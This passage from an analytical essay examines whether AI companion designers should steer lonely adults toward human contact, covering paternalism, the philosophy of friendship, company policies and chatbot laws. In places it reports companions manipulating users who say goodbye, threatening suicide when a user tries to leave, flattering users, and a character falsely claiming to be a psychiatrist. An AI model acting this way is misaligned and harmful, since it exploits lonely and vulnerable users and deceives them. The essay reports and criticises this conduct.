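A company will also lose contact with the people in most danger if its most attached users move elsewhere and the casual ones quit. Luong estimated that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on it and the top 1% three to four hours, which would mean the top 1% accounted for 6% to 8% of all the time spent. That is less concentrated than the use of most drugs, but these users could still bear a large share of the harm if long sessions are more dangerous per hour.

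### When an hour of AI company is worth having

The formula leaves out what a companion is worth to a lonely person and what it displaces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an hour of AI company is worth 1 and an hour of human contact is worth 4. If p is the chance that an hour with the AI displaces an hour with a person, the average net value of the AI hour is

1 − 4p

The net benefit of an hour with the companion is positive only when p, the chance of missing time with other people, is below 25%. For a housebound woman with no relatives nearby, that chance is 5%, and each hour leaves her better off by 0.8. For a student who lives among friends, the chance is 40%, and each hour is a loss of 0.6. The same product can therefore be good for an isolated user and bad for a connected one, even if both enjoy it equally.

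The threshold depends on how much an hour with the AI is worth compared with an hour with a person, and the trials suggest different answers. Just after a chat, the AI relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. If the two hours are worth the same, an hour with the AI can't be a net loss, however often it displaces a person. But over two weeks, only the human partner reduced usual loneliness. If only lasting relief counts, an hour with the AI is worth nothing and any displacement is a loss. The ratio of 1 to 4 is a guess between these extremes.

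The chance that talking to a companion displaces time with other people also varies from hour to hour. The student's friends are asleep at three in the morning, so a conversation then takes no time away from them, though the student may lose sleep. The widower talks to his companion for about 60 hours a month, mostly when he would otherwise be alone, whereas his sister's monthly dinner lasts three hours.

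| What the widower does in a month | Value if an hour with his sister is worth 4 | Value if it is worth 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the dinner, has no companion | 12 | 75 |
| Talks to the companion every night, skips the dinner | 60 | 60 |
| Goes to the dinner, talks to the companion on the other nights | 70 | 133 |

The second column of values may be more accurate for him, because his sister is the only person he sees. In that case, a companion that makes him skip the dinner leaves him worse off than having no companion, even though it displaces human contact only 5% of the time. Under either set of values, he is best off with both the dinner and the companion.

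These sums cover only one month, and long-term effects could reverse them. The housebound woman's gain of 0.8 disappears if each hour with the companion also reduces her later human contact by 12 minutes, perhaps because she gets out of the habit of phoning people. The student's loss disappears if each hour leads to nine extra minutes of human contact, perhaps because he uses it to rehearse difficult conversations. The shift towards confiding in AI and the experiment on rehearsal provide some evidence for these mechanisms, but no study has measured either effect in minutes over several years.

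Young people have the most future contact to lose. Gill (2025), in *Synthetic companions, real risks*, warns that effortless relationships could delay the skills boys and young men need for real ones. Gill also argues that the people who might gain most from companions are those most exposed to harm. Gill cites a survey in which more than half of the men who used AI for romance or sex scored as at risk of depression. If Gill is right, a company that excludes vulnerable users to protect them would also exclude the people who might gain most.

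### Does harm reduction already include steering?

In public health, harm reduction has usually meant more than making a product safer. Sircar and colleagues point out that methadone programmes tied the drug to medical and social support, encouraged patients to stop, and never marketed opioids to the general public. Sircar and colleagues treat stopping as an end goal, which the International Harm Reduction Association does not, but both reject making it a condition of help.

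Some proposals for AI companions follow the same pattern. *Managing vulnerability* (Isaac, Dave and Adirim, 2026) reports on a discussion among 15 patients, clinicians, researchers and advocates, who considered harm reduction the most pragmatic principle for companions aimed at young adults with chronic illness. For them, harm reduction included clear routes to human support. Gill compares a good companion to a spotter at the gym, who steps in when someone is struggling and steps away afterwards.

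Steering users toward other people is therefore part of harm reduction. A companion can suggest the dinner, help the widower write to his sister, and talk to him the next evening whatever he decides. It then encourages contact with other people without requiring it. If a company makes the conversations safer but its companion never mentions other people, the company has adopted only the part of harm reduction that doesn't threaten its revenue.

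The two approaches differ in how much they pressure the user. The widower can change his mind about a time limit he sets himself, but a limit the provider imposes, a refusal to keep him company or a closed account makes him give up some companionship whether or not he has anyone else to talk to. Steering needn't reduce his use much. He could go to all his sister's dinners and still talk to the companion for two hours on all the other nights of the month.

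## May designers steer lonely adults away from a companion they want?

When a company steers the widower towards his sister, it tries to change how a competent adult spends his evenings without being asked. Interfering with someone's choices for his own good is paternalism. People accept paternalism from doctors only within limits, and a company that sells companionship has a weaker claim to it.

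The arguments against steering are that adults may choose their own company and that repeated advice can humiliate people who have no one. The arguments for it are that people offer something software can't and that acceptable companions could give society an excuse to neglect the isolated. None of these settles the matter for every user, because each depends on facts about the person, especially whether they have anyone to see.

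### Choosing one's own company

The philosopher Neil McArthur defends people who fall in love with chatbots in Coast Reporter's *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn't judge*. His argument has two premises:

1. If an intimate choice harms nobody else, other people should respect it.
2. Having a relationship with an AI is an intimate choice that usually doesn't harm anyone else.

We should therefore respect a lonely adult's choice of an AI companion. McArthur thinks most people already accept the general principle. He adds that human relationships are risky too, and cites research that found relationship distress to be about as strongly linked to mental illness as many other well-known predictors. Yet we don't expect dating sites to remind their members that they could see their friends instead.

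The claim that nobody else is harmed is mostly right. The widower's sister loses his company when he skips dinner, but adults are free to disappoint their relatives. A father who neglects his children to talk to a chatbot does harm them, and other people may object to the neglect, whatever its cause.

Designers can also respect a choice and still comment on it. McArthur argues against judging users, but he wants the public to be taught what chatbots are and what problems can arise. He also wants governments to hold companies accountable when their chatbots encourage harmful behaviour, require better privacy protection, and consider limits for young people. A companion that mentions the sister's invitation and then drops the subject is consistent with his position. The autonomy argument is a reason not to pressure users, and a stronger reason not to take the companion away.

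But it assumes the choice is really the user's own. A preference may deserve less weight if the product created it, or if the person had no alternative.

### When there is little else to choose

The best evidence on constrained choice comes from a small study by Data & Society. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over six months, some also kept four-week diaries, joined focus groups or gave a final interview.

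Many participants had turned to a chatbot because other support was missing or cost too much. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had moved for work or study and lost their therapist and their friends at the same time. A remote worker with few outside contacts said, "I sometimes rely on Claude to be my pseudo friend." Another participant said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through."

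The participants also knew a good deal about the risks. They worried about dependence, flattery and privacy, and several had written instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them. They kept using it because stopping would have meant losing support that was cheap, immediate and free of judgement. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that these users lacked alternatives, and that telling them more about the risks would not provide any.

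The study shows that such constrained choices occur, but not how common they are. The participants were volunteers who may have thought about their use more than most people do. The researchers excluded anyone in acute distress, and acknowledge that they began with the view that current AI governance was inadequate.

When people lack alternatives, they may stop wanting them. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and often illustrate it with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Mengqi Shi (2026) raises this worry about older adults, who may come to expect less from relationships and so become less capable of real human connection. The widower, for example, might conclude after a year of easy conversation that he never much liked dinners. But this had not happened to the woman who used the chatbot while still wishing she had somebody to talk to instead.

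Other participants had people to talk to and still chose the chatbot. Some didn't want to burden their friends. One felt judged by real people even while believing that those people weren't judging them. An early report on the study, *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025), describes someone who compared talking to a chatbot to shining a flashlight on their emotions, and therapy to turning on all the lights. That person had a reason to prefer the chatbot at least some of the time, and a free therapist might not change that.

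The product can also shape what users want. One participant complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another, who had spent hours at a time with a romantic companion, noticed something like withdrawal after cutting back. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* calls for safety measures against companions that threaten suicide when a user tries to end the relationship. A user who stays because of such a threat hasn't chosen freely. Subtler influence is harder to judge. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence, but that companions may weaken it by creating emotional dependence.

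These two doubts about the user's preference call for different remedies. If the product created the preference through manipulation, the company should remove the manipulation and see what the user does then. If he prefers the companion because he has no alternative, someone should offer him one. Neither doubt is a good reason to take the companion away, because that would not give him more choice.

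People can still have the right to decide when their options are limited. They choose jobs, homes and even spouses from a short list, often under the influence of advertising. If a lack of good options took away a person's right to decide, the poorest and loneliest people would have the least say over their own lives.

Some critics think the companies' profits change this. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companions can exploit vulnerable users through new forms of digital intimacy, and *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) accuses the companies behind chatbots of profiting from people's social difficulties. Even if both criticisms are fair, an exploited buyer can still be better off with the product than without it. The exploitation would give the company a duty to treat him better, and give him a reason to distrust its advice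 about how to live.

### What people can offer that software can't

The main argument for steering is that human company is worth more than a simulation of it. It also has two premises:

1. Relationships with people have a value that no simulation can supply.
2. A lonely person who has a companion is more likely to miss out on that value.

If both are true, a designer who cares about users has a reason to direct them towards other people.

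The psychologist Paul Bloom supports this view, though not for everyone. In *Will AI cure loneliness?*, a podcast interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), he says loneliness makes people look for company and work at keeping it, much as hunger makes them look for food. Someone who never felt lonely might have no reason to make friends or fall in love. Bloom also thinks the awkward reactions of others help people improve. A man who bores his friends with a story may tell it better next time, but a chatbot that calls all his stories fascinating gives him no reason to.

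Loneliness, like hunger, is a useful signal only to someone who can act on it. Bloom accepts this, and gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia who lives in an institution and has no visitors. If a chatbot could be a satisfying companion to that person, he says, it would be "monstrous" to deny it to them. He and Eagleman compare AI companions to opiates, which doctors give to dying patients in severe pain but would not give to a 17-year-old with a sore back. Bloom doesn't think there is a sharp line between the two cases.

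Companions may not relieve loneliness for long, since the relief they gave in trials was mostly brief. A widower who still wakes up lonely still has a reason to ring his sister. But he may feel loneliest at nine in the evening, when he could phone her, and if the companion makes him feel better then, he may not call.

Bloom thinks human relationships have value beyond their usefulness. Big Think's *The psychology of solitude, perversion, and AI companionship* quotes him describing loneliness as the feeling that you aren't loved, needed or respected. Software can make people feel listened to, but it doesn't need them for anything. It also has no choice about talking to its user, unlike a friend who agrees to meet for a drink. Bloom told Eagleman that he would be disappointed if one of his sons left a girlfriend for an AI, even if the AI made him happier for a time. He compared it to the philosopher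 Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people wonderful experiences while they lie asleep. Many people would refuse to enter the machine because they want more than the feeling of living a life.

However, Bloom also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. The article proposes that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because AI can simulate empathy without some human biases.

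### Is a companion a friend?

Philosophers who deny that AI can be a friend usually start from mutual care. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, sets out two conditions for friendship. Each person must care about the other for the other's own sake, and this care must dispose them to look after each other. Helton argues that current chatbots can't meet the first condition because they have no feelings or deep values, and that users can't meet the second because a chatbot has no interests of its own to serve. Similarly, someone who services a car looks after it for the sake of whoever drives it.

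Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, make a similar argument and test it on an imaginary chatbot called Lamentbot, which plays a miserable person so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made Lamentbot cheerful would break it, so even the character's apparent happiness or misery serves a human purpose. They conclude that trying to solve loneliness with technology is a "conceptual confusion", because only friendship solves loneliness and a tool can't be a friend.

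That conclusion goes too far. Loneliness is a painful feeling, and a tool might ease it without being a friend. Experiments would have to show whether it does. A tool might also help someone find a friend, for example by helping them write to an old colleague. Lott and Hasselberger themselves accept that companions may benefit some people, though they expect the benefits to be limited.

In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that treating a chatbot as a friend is bad in itself, because the person tries to exercise a central human capacity and can't succeed. A researcher who relies on pseudo-science is in a similar position, since the method can't produce the knowledge she wants. But Helton allows that relief from painful loneliness might outweigh this, leaving an isolated person better off overall with the relationship.

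A reader named Luke objected in the comments that nothing is wrong with a person who chooses to tie his own legs together, even if he then can't walk. By analogy, someone who knowingly treats a chatbot like a friend to feel less lonely has got what he wanted. This seems right about users who treat the conversations as a kind of play. It seems less true of the man in Vecchione and colleagues' study who told his companion, "I know you're not real, but I really, really wish you were here." He was not deceived, but he wanted something the companion could not give him.

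John Danaher defends friendship with machines in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sets out the argument in more detail. It distinguishes friendships of utility, friendships of pleasure, and the kind Aristotle valued most, in which friends share values and make each other better. This last kind is usually said to require mutual concern, honesty, rough equality and a variety of shared activities. Critics say that robots can't meet these requirements. Danaher replies that we never see into our human friends' minds either, and judge them by how they behave. If a robot behaved as well as a human friend does, we would have no better reason to doubt its friendship than the human's.

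Prvulovich (2025) answers in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* that behaviour isn't our only evidence of feelings. We each know that we have feelings, and other people resemble us, so they probably have them too. We also know roughly how a language model produces its replies. An audience doesn't believe in an actor's grief, however perfect the tears look, because they know it is a play. This is a good reply to Danaher about existing chatbots, though it assumes that predicting text doesn't give rise to feelings, which some philosophers would question.

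Danaher's other defence is more useful to designers because it doesn't depend on what AI is like inside. It holds that even if a robot can't be an ideal friend, it can be pleasant or useful company, and that such relationships have value without being mutual. The essay mentions Boomer, a bomb disposal robot that American soldiers in Iraq honoured with a funeral and a 21-gun salute. Limited relationships between people are also worth keeping, such as one with a tennis partner you meet only to play tennis.

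Human friendship can have a special value and a companion can still be worth having, unless the companion keeps people from friendship. Danaher considers whether people who get used to shallow relationships with robots will start to treat their friends the same way, but thinks the fear is overstated. The evidence is too weak to settle whether companions displace friendship. The human-contact argument therefore gives a designer a reason to mention people the user could realistically see, but not to take a companion away from someone who can see nobody.

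### Would good companions let society off?

The complacency argument concerns how companions affect people other than their users. Society owes isolated people help in finding human company, but if companions make isolation easier to bear, voters, relatives and care homes will feel less pressure to provide that help. Designers should therefore not present a companion as an acceptable answer to loneliness.

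Several writers share part of this worry. The Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* argues that AI did not create the loneliness epidemic and can't solve it, and urges the Church and civil society to invest money and time in human institutions such as schools. It also wants laws to limit vulnerable groups' access to companions. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop asking one another for sympathy, since asking is often an imposition, and will also stop giving it. For example, if the widower describes his bad nights only to the companion, his sister may assume that he is coping and stop asking how he is.

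The temptation to rely on machines will probably grow. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) notes that longer lives and fewer births mean fewer future caregivers in wealthy societies. It also reports that no long-term datasets yet exist on older adults' use of AI tools. Without such data, it is hard to know whether human services shrink where companions spread.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that keeping companions unattractive would lead to more human help. Withholding comfort from one person doesn't create a service for another. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 60% of American therapists were not taking new patients, and note that such failures of care predate AI chatbots. If lonely people's suffering were enough to produce services, those services should have existed already. Withholding a companion also certainly harms the isolated person,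 while the political benefit is speculative. A hospital would not refuse painkillers to patients on a waiting list in the hope that their complaints would bring in money for more surgeons.

Machines might even improve some human relationships. The IEET essay argues that people often avoid elderly relatives because caring for them is uncomfortable, and that dependence makes it hard for them to treat each other as equals. If a robot took over some of the care, they might become better friends. This applies more clearly to a robot that helps someone dress than to one that chats, but a companion could help in a similar way. The widower's sister might find dinner easier if she were not the only one who heard about his grief.

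The rest of the complacency argument is a complaint about institutions. A care home that cancels volunteer visits because its residents now have AI companions is using their comfort as an excuse to save money. The company can avoid encouraging this without taking anything from residents. It can decline to advertise the companion to care homes as a replacement for visits or to count hours of AI conversation as social contact in its reports.

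### When advice humiliates

Advice to see friends can hurt someone who has none, because it implies that he is neglecting his friends or should have made some. A person who made this mistake once would apologise, but a companion may repeat it every night, each time reminding him of what he lacks. A company should not humiliate its customers in this way, even with good intentions.

Discouraging users could be especially damaging because many people turn to chatbots to escape judgement. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study described shame about needing help or fear of becoming the friend who always complains. If the chatbot sounded like a disappointed relative, they would lose part of what they came for and might stop confiding in anyone.

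Some design proposals take too little account of this. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recommends constant reminders that companions aren't human, and suggests they could also prompt users to take breaks and spend time with their human social networks. *“Death” of a Chatbot* describes AI companions as bridges to human relationships and proposes that platforms direct users towards the people who matter most to them. Such prompts may suit someone who has drifted away from his friends, but a woman whose friends have all died needs a different suggestion or none at all.

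How often such advice shames people is an open question, and it probably depends on the wording. "You should see your friends more" comments on the user's life, whereas "A volunteer could phone you on Thursdays. Would you like me to arrange it?" offers something the user may not have known about. *“Death” of a Chatbot* favours prompts that are specific enough to act on, which would avoid some of the insult.

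A companion can also be disrespectful if it never mentions other people to a lonely man, because it treats him as though nobody could want his company. The respectful course is to ask him whether he would like more human contact and to believe his answer. If he says no, the companion can leave the subject alone until something changes, such as a new neighbour or an invitation. Whoever writes the question should first try to imagine his situation. Bloom told Eagleman that people who mock chatbot users are often socially successful, and should think harder about the lives of those who aren't.

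### Informing, persuading, nudging and blocking

A company can influence the widower in four ways, and each needs a different justification.

| Method | How it works | Example | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives him facts and leaves him to draw the conclusion | "Your sister's dinner is tomorrow at seven." | The facts are true, relevant and tactfully put |
| Persuading | Gives him reasons to choose one option | "You said you enjoyed the last one. Could you go for an hour?" | The reasons are honest, fit his own aims and leave him free to refuse |
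| Nudging | Makes one option easier or more noticeable, and keeps the others open | The session winds down at eleven unless he taps to continue | He can see it and easily switch it off, and would probably approve of it on reflection |
| Blocking | Removes an option | The account closes after an hour | Serious danger, harm to others, or his own earlier request |

Informing users needs the least justification, because it improves their choice without making it for them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. A companion is more like the risky bridge, and its users have often been warned already. Information can still change behaviour.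 After learning that some chatbots manipulate people who say goodbye, one participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study began to move away from those platforms.

Persuasion is harder to justify when it comes from a companion, because the user may be attached to it. "I'd be so proud of you if you went" might get the widower to dinner, but it would exploit his wish to please software that can't feel pride, which is dishonest even if the outcome is good. The companion should give him reasons that would be just as good coming from a stranger.

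In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Critics object that nudges can work without people noticing. But a companion must have some default, and many current defaults encourage people to stay. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study observed that "every chat ends with a series of questions". Removing those questions only stops the company from pushing users in the direction that suits it, so it isn't paternalistic.

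A default that discourages use needs more justification. Vecchione and colleagues recommend built-in friction, stopping points that users define, and a lower intensity when conversations become long or repetitive. They argue that a company shouldn't expect people in distress to control the chatbot on their own. That is a good reason to turn on helpful settings by default, but users must be able to turn them off once and have them stay off. If a lonely man has to override the settings every night before he can talk, the company has begun to block him without admitting it.

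Blocking overrides the user's decision, so it is justified only when the other methods aren't enough. One such case is when the user has asked for it, for example by setting a limit that he can't lift until the next morning. Another is immediate danger. If a companion is reinforcing a delusion or helping someone plan a suicide, it should stop whether or not the user consents. Even then, the company should block only the dangerous part of the conversation where it can. The autonomy argument carries less weight for children, so stronger limits are easier to justify.

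Rare cases of serious harm don't by themselves justify blocking everyone from using an AI companion. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom argues that the useful question is whether people become depressed, delusional or suicidal more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, a parent or a close friend. That comparison is too demanding for users who have no therapist or close friend, because the relevant comparison for them is with talking to nobody.

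### The widower and a woman with no one left

The widower has a sister who invites him to dinner, so the human-contact argument applies to him. His companion may tell him about the invitation, remind him that he enjoyed the last dinner, and offer to help him reply. If he declines, it should drop the subject for that evening. It may still mention her next invitation, because a grieving man who refuses dinner in March may feel differently in June.

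The companion can let conversations end without prompting him to continue, and it can wind them down at eleven if he is free to change the setting. A compulsory one-hour limit would be much harder to defend, because he understands what the companion is and two hours of conversation a night are not an emergency. If he asks the company never to mention his sister, it should comply, though it might ask him some months later whether he still wants that. If the company closed his account to get him out of the house, it would risk his comfort on the chance that he would go to see her.

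A housebound woman of 84 with no living relatives or friends might talk to a companion for most of the afternoon. Bloom's concession was meant for people like her. Telling her to call a friend would be cruel, and the human-contact argument gives little reason to discourage her use, because she has hardly any human company for the companion to displace. Her choice is more constrained than the widower's, which is a reason to offer her more options rather than remove the one she has.

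The companion can still ask whether she would like someone to visit or phone. If she would, it should suggest a specific service that has room for her and help her arrange the first call. If she says she is content, it should accept her answer. Helton would say that something is still missing from her afternoons, and she might agree, but she can reasonably decide that the comfort is worth having anyway. The company should also make sure nobody uses her time with the companion as a reason to cut the visits she does receive.

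She may not be completely alone. The IEET essay notes that elderly people sometimes become friends with their care workers. If somebody brings her lunch, the companion can ask what they talked about and perhaps help her think of a question for tomorrow.

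## Which approach have companies and lawmakers taken?

The published policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with an assistant that tells the widower about his sister's dinner, offers to help him reply and then leaves the decision to him. Lawmakers have paid more attention to crises and to children. Most of their rules make companions safer without limiting how much adults use them, but some lawmakers want to exclude minors, as Character.AI already does.

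### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2025 the company made explicit that a model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. In that month's version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also told the assistant to help distressed users feel heard, gently encourage them to look for further support, and never "change or quit the conversation". This combines harm reduction with steering, because the assistant mentions other people but stays available whatever the user decides.

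A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the Spec around five values. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage on paternalism. The model may point out that a user could regret a choice, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. On that principle, ChatGPT could remind the widower that he enjoyed the last dinner, but it couldn't cut his sessions short based on its own conclusion that he would be happier elsewhere.

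The Spec also ranks rules by who can override them. In the 2025 version, the ban on encouraging self-harm was a root-level rule, which users and developers can't change, while the advice to encourage further support was a user-level default. So the widower could probably have told ChatGPT to stop bringing up his sister. A company that built a companion on the same model could also have switched off the suggestions, possibly for worse reasons.

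KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec dropped most of the detailed rules on style and left more to users' preferences. That is sensible for most purposes, but a lonely user may prefer a style that deepens his attachment to the AI. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, simulated users could get such a style by asking for it.

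Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules and more on character, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The housebound 84-year-old woman would probably endorse her reliance, so Claude would have little reason to discourage it. But showing concern for a user is also a sign of investment, one of the behaviours that together strengthened attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Nobody seems to have tested whether such concern leads users to spend time with other people or to talk to the AI more.

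### How the models behave

OpenAI concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that more than 170 mental health experts helped to develop. In OpenAI's tests, the number of replies in sensitive conversations that fell short of what the company wanted dropped by 65% to 80%.

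Platformer reports, for example, that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to express appreciation when a user said they liked talking to it more than to people, and then gently affirm the value of human connection. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models, so a version that encourages dependence should now do worse in testing.

These tests measure what the model writes, and OpenAI both sets the standard and reports the score. OpenAI has described using a second model to grade replies against the Spec, with a short rubric for each test. A reply can pass every test without leading the user to contact a friend. Measuring that effect would require a trial that follows users and records whom they see.

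The company's commitment on engagement is even harder to check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. To verify this, an outsider would need to know which measurements OpenAI uses to decide which version of a model to release.

### Replika and Character.AI

The companion apps Replika and Character.AI both used manipulative replies when users said goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, but both have also adopted safety measures, such as referring users to crisis lines. Replika removed erotic role-play in response to a regulator, then partly restored it in response to customers. Neither change was part of a plan to help users depend on the app less.

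Companies' stated policies also need to be checked against their practice. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the company had claimed to exclude minors but had no effective way to keep them out.

In about a year, Character.AI went from referring users in crisis to help to excluding minors from open-ended chat. Parents sued the company in late 2024 over their son's death. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislators, describes the letter that 44 state attorneys general sent the company in August 2025 and the inquiry that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened in September. In October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit, and closed the chats on 25 November.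 Teenagers could still use its characters to make stories and videos.

No published study seems to have measured how many of the excluded teenagers moved to other sites, lost interest or saw more of their friends. Character.AI could publish part of the answer from its own records, such as how many accounts it closed and how many of those users came back claiming to be adults. Researchers would have to ask teenagers about the rest.

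Excluding teenagers also did nothing for the adults who stayed. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character named Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", according to JCOTS. That claim could mislead an adult in distress as easily as a teenager.

### What the laws require

American states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Many of the bills copy California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025. None of the federal bills had become law when JCOTS surveyed them in August. The House of Representatives had passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, while the stricter GUARD Act had only been introduced in the Senate. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that in some ways went further than any of these.

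| Measure | Provisions that make use safer | Provisions meant to reduce use |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts; notices that the companion isn't human | None |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm; no sexual material for known minors; notice that the chatbot is an AI where users might be misled | Break reminders every three hours for minors |
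| KIDS Act (passed by the House) | Crisis resources for minors; notice that the chatbot isn't human | Break reminders for minors after three hours |
| GUARD Act (introduced) | No chatbots that engage minors sexually or encourage them towards suicide, self-harm or violence; repeated notices | No AI companions for minors; age checks for all companion users |
| China's draft rules (2025) | Human takeover when a user threatens suicide; easy exit; no designs intended to replace social contact or create dependence | Reminder to pause after two hours; guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions |

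The notices could count as either harm reduction or discouragement. They make use safer if they stop someone from mistaking a chatbot for a person. Some legislators also hope the notices will weaken attachment, but this is doubtful when users already know they are talking to a chatbot. One New York bill proposed telling users that a companion "is unable to feel emotion".

Break reminders will reach few people. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, so the widower would see only the first. Even on OpenCharacter, only the heaviest users talked for three hours in a whole day. JCOTS recommends a reminder every two hours for users of all ages, but that would still miss most heavy users.

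Crisis protocols matter more, because rare conversations can account for much of the total harm. Lawmakers and companies disagree about what a chatbot should do in a crisis. *From Bans to Recalls*, by the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026), describes an Illinois bill that would make providers freeze dangerous conversations. OpenAI's 2025 Spec, by contrast, told the assistant never to quit a conversation. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages about self-harm but that ChatGPT never ended the conversations. Ni and Yang warn that an abrupt ending could itself do harm.

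*AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, an essay by J. B. Branch in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that if a conversation continues towards danger, the company should connect the user directly to a trained person. This would avoid leaving the user alone, but it would need a lot of staff. If a tenth of the roughly one million ChatGPT users who show suicidal signs each week needed half an hour with a counsellor, the calls would take 50,000 hours a week, or full-time work for about 1,400 people.

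Few of the laws deal with companies' incentive to keep people talking. Washington State's March 2026 law prohibits manipulative engagement features, and bills elsewhere would impose a duty of loyalty, which forbids a company to put engagement ahead of its users' well-being. Bernstein argues that such a duty could protect adults as well as children. It could also cover new tactics that a list of banned features would miss. But the duty is vague, so a court would have to decide whether, for example, a warm reply to a widower at midnight served him or the company.

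China's draft goes further on this point, since it would forbid companies to make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It would also ban services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, which no American measure in the table does. If the widower qualifies as elderly, his companion could not play his late wife.

Enforcement may be the weakest part of the American laws. JCOTS points out that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are unclear, that no technical agency exists to clarify them, and that state attorneys general are short of resources. Several advocacy groups withdrew support for SB 243 after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for instance by exempting smart speakers and video games.

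### Why minors are a different case

The argument for respecting a lonely person's choice of company is weaker for children than for adults. The widower can compare an evening at home with dinner with his sister, but a 13-year-old who has never had a close friend has no such experience to draw on, and may be giving up the chance to gain it. The law already treats minors as less able to consent to risks. Issues in Science and Technology cites age limits on tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Roper v. Simmons*, which ended the death penalty for minors partly because of their immaturity.

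The second reason is that adolescents are still learning how to get on with people. Bernstein describes research in which disagreement, embarrassment and conflict with peers helped young people develop an identity and social competence. A companion that is always available and reassuring removes these experiences. An adult who spends two years with a companion may get out of practice, but a teenager may never learn the skills.

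Defenders reply that shy teenagers can practise social skills on a chatbot. Some surely do, but only 7% of teenage users in the Common Sense Media survey said they used companions for this. Bernstein adds that, in early research, young people with weak social skills were the most likely to retreat to bots and the least likely to look for the human contact they needed. If so, the teenagers whom chatbot practice is meant to help are the least likely to go on to real conversations.

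Most of this evidence is indirect. The research on friction is about children's friendships, not chatbots, and the American Psychological Association's warning that companions "may displace" healthy relationships is a judgement about risk. Bernstein also cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. Companion apps can't have caused most of that, because few people used them before 2022. JCOTS concludes that scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots is limited, and that both adults and minors have suffered documented harm. No long randomised trial has followed children who use companions, and an ethics committee might well refuse to approve one.

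Brain development is a poor basis for setting a limit at exactly 18. Bernstein and Branch both point out that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and impulse control, keeps maturing into the mid-twenties. That would justify protecting university students as much as 17-year-old pupils. Any age limit is partly arbitrary, but consent and social learning are better reasons why society might choose the end of school.

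Excluding minors from AI companions would hurt isolated teenagers most. Like some adults, a bullied pupil with no close friends may have only a companion to talk to. But a child's isolation is easier for adults to change, since schools and parents see the child every day. A state that takes away the companion should make sure that schools and parents reduce the child's isolation.

### Bans as product recalls

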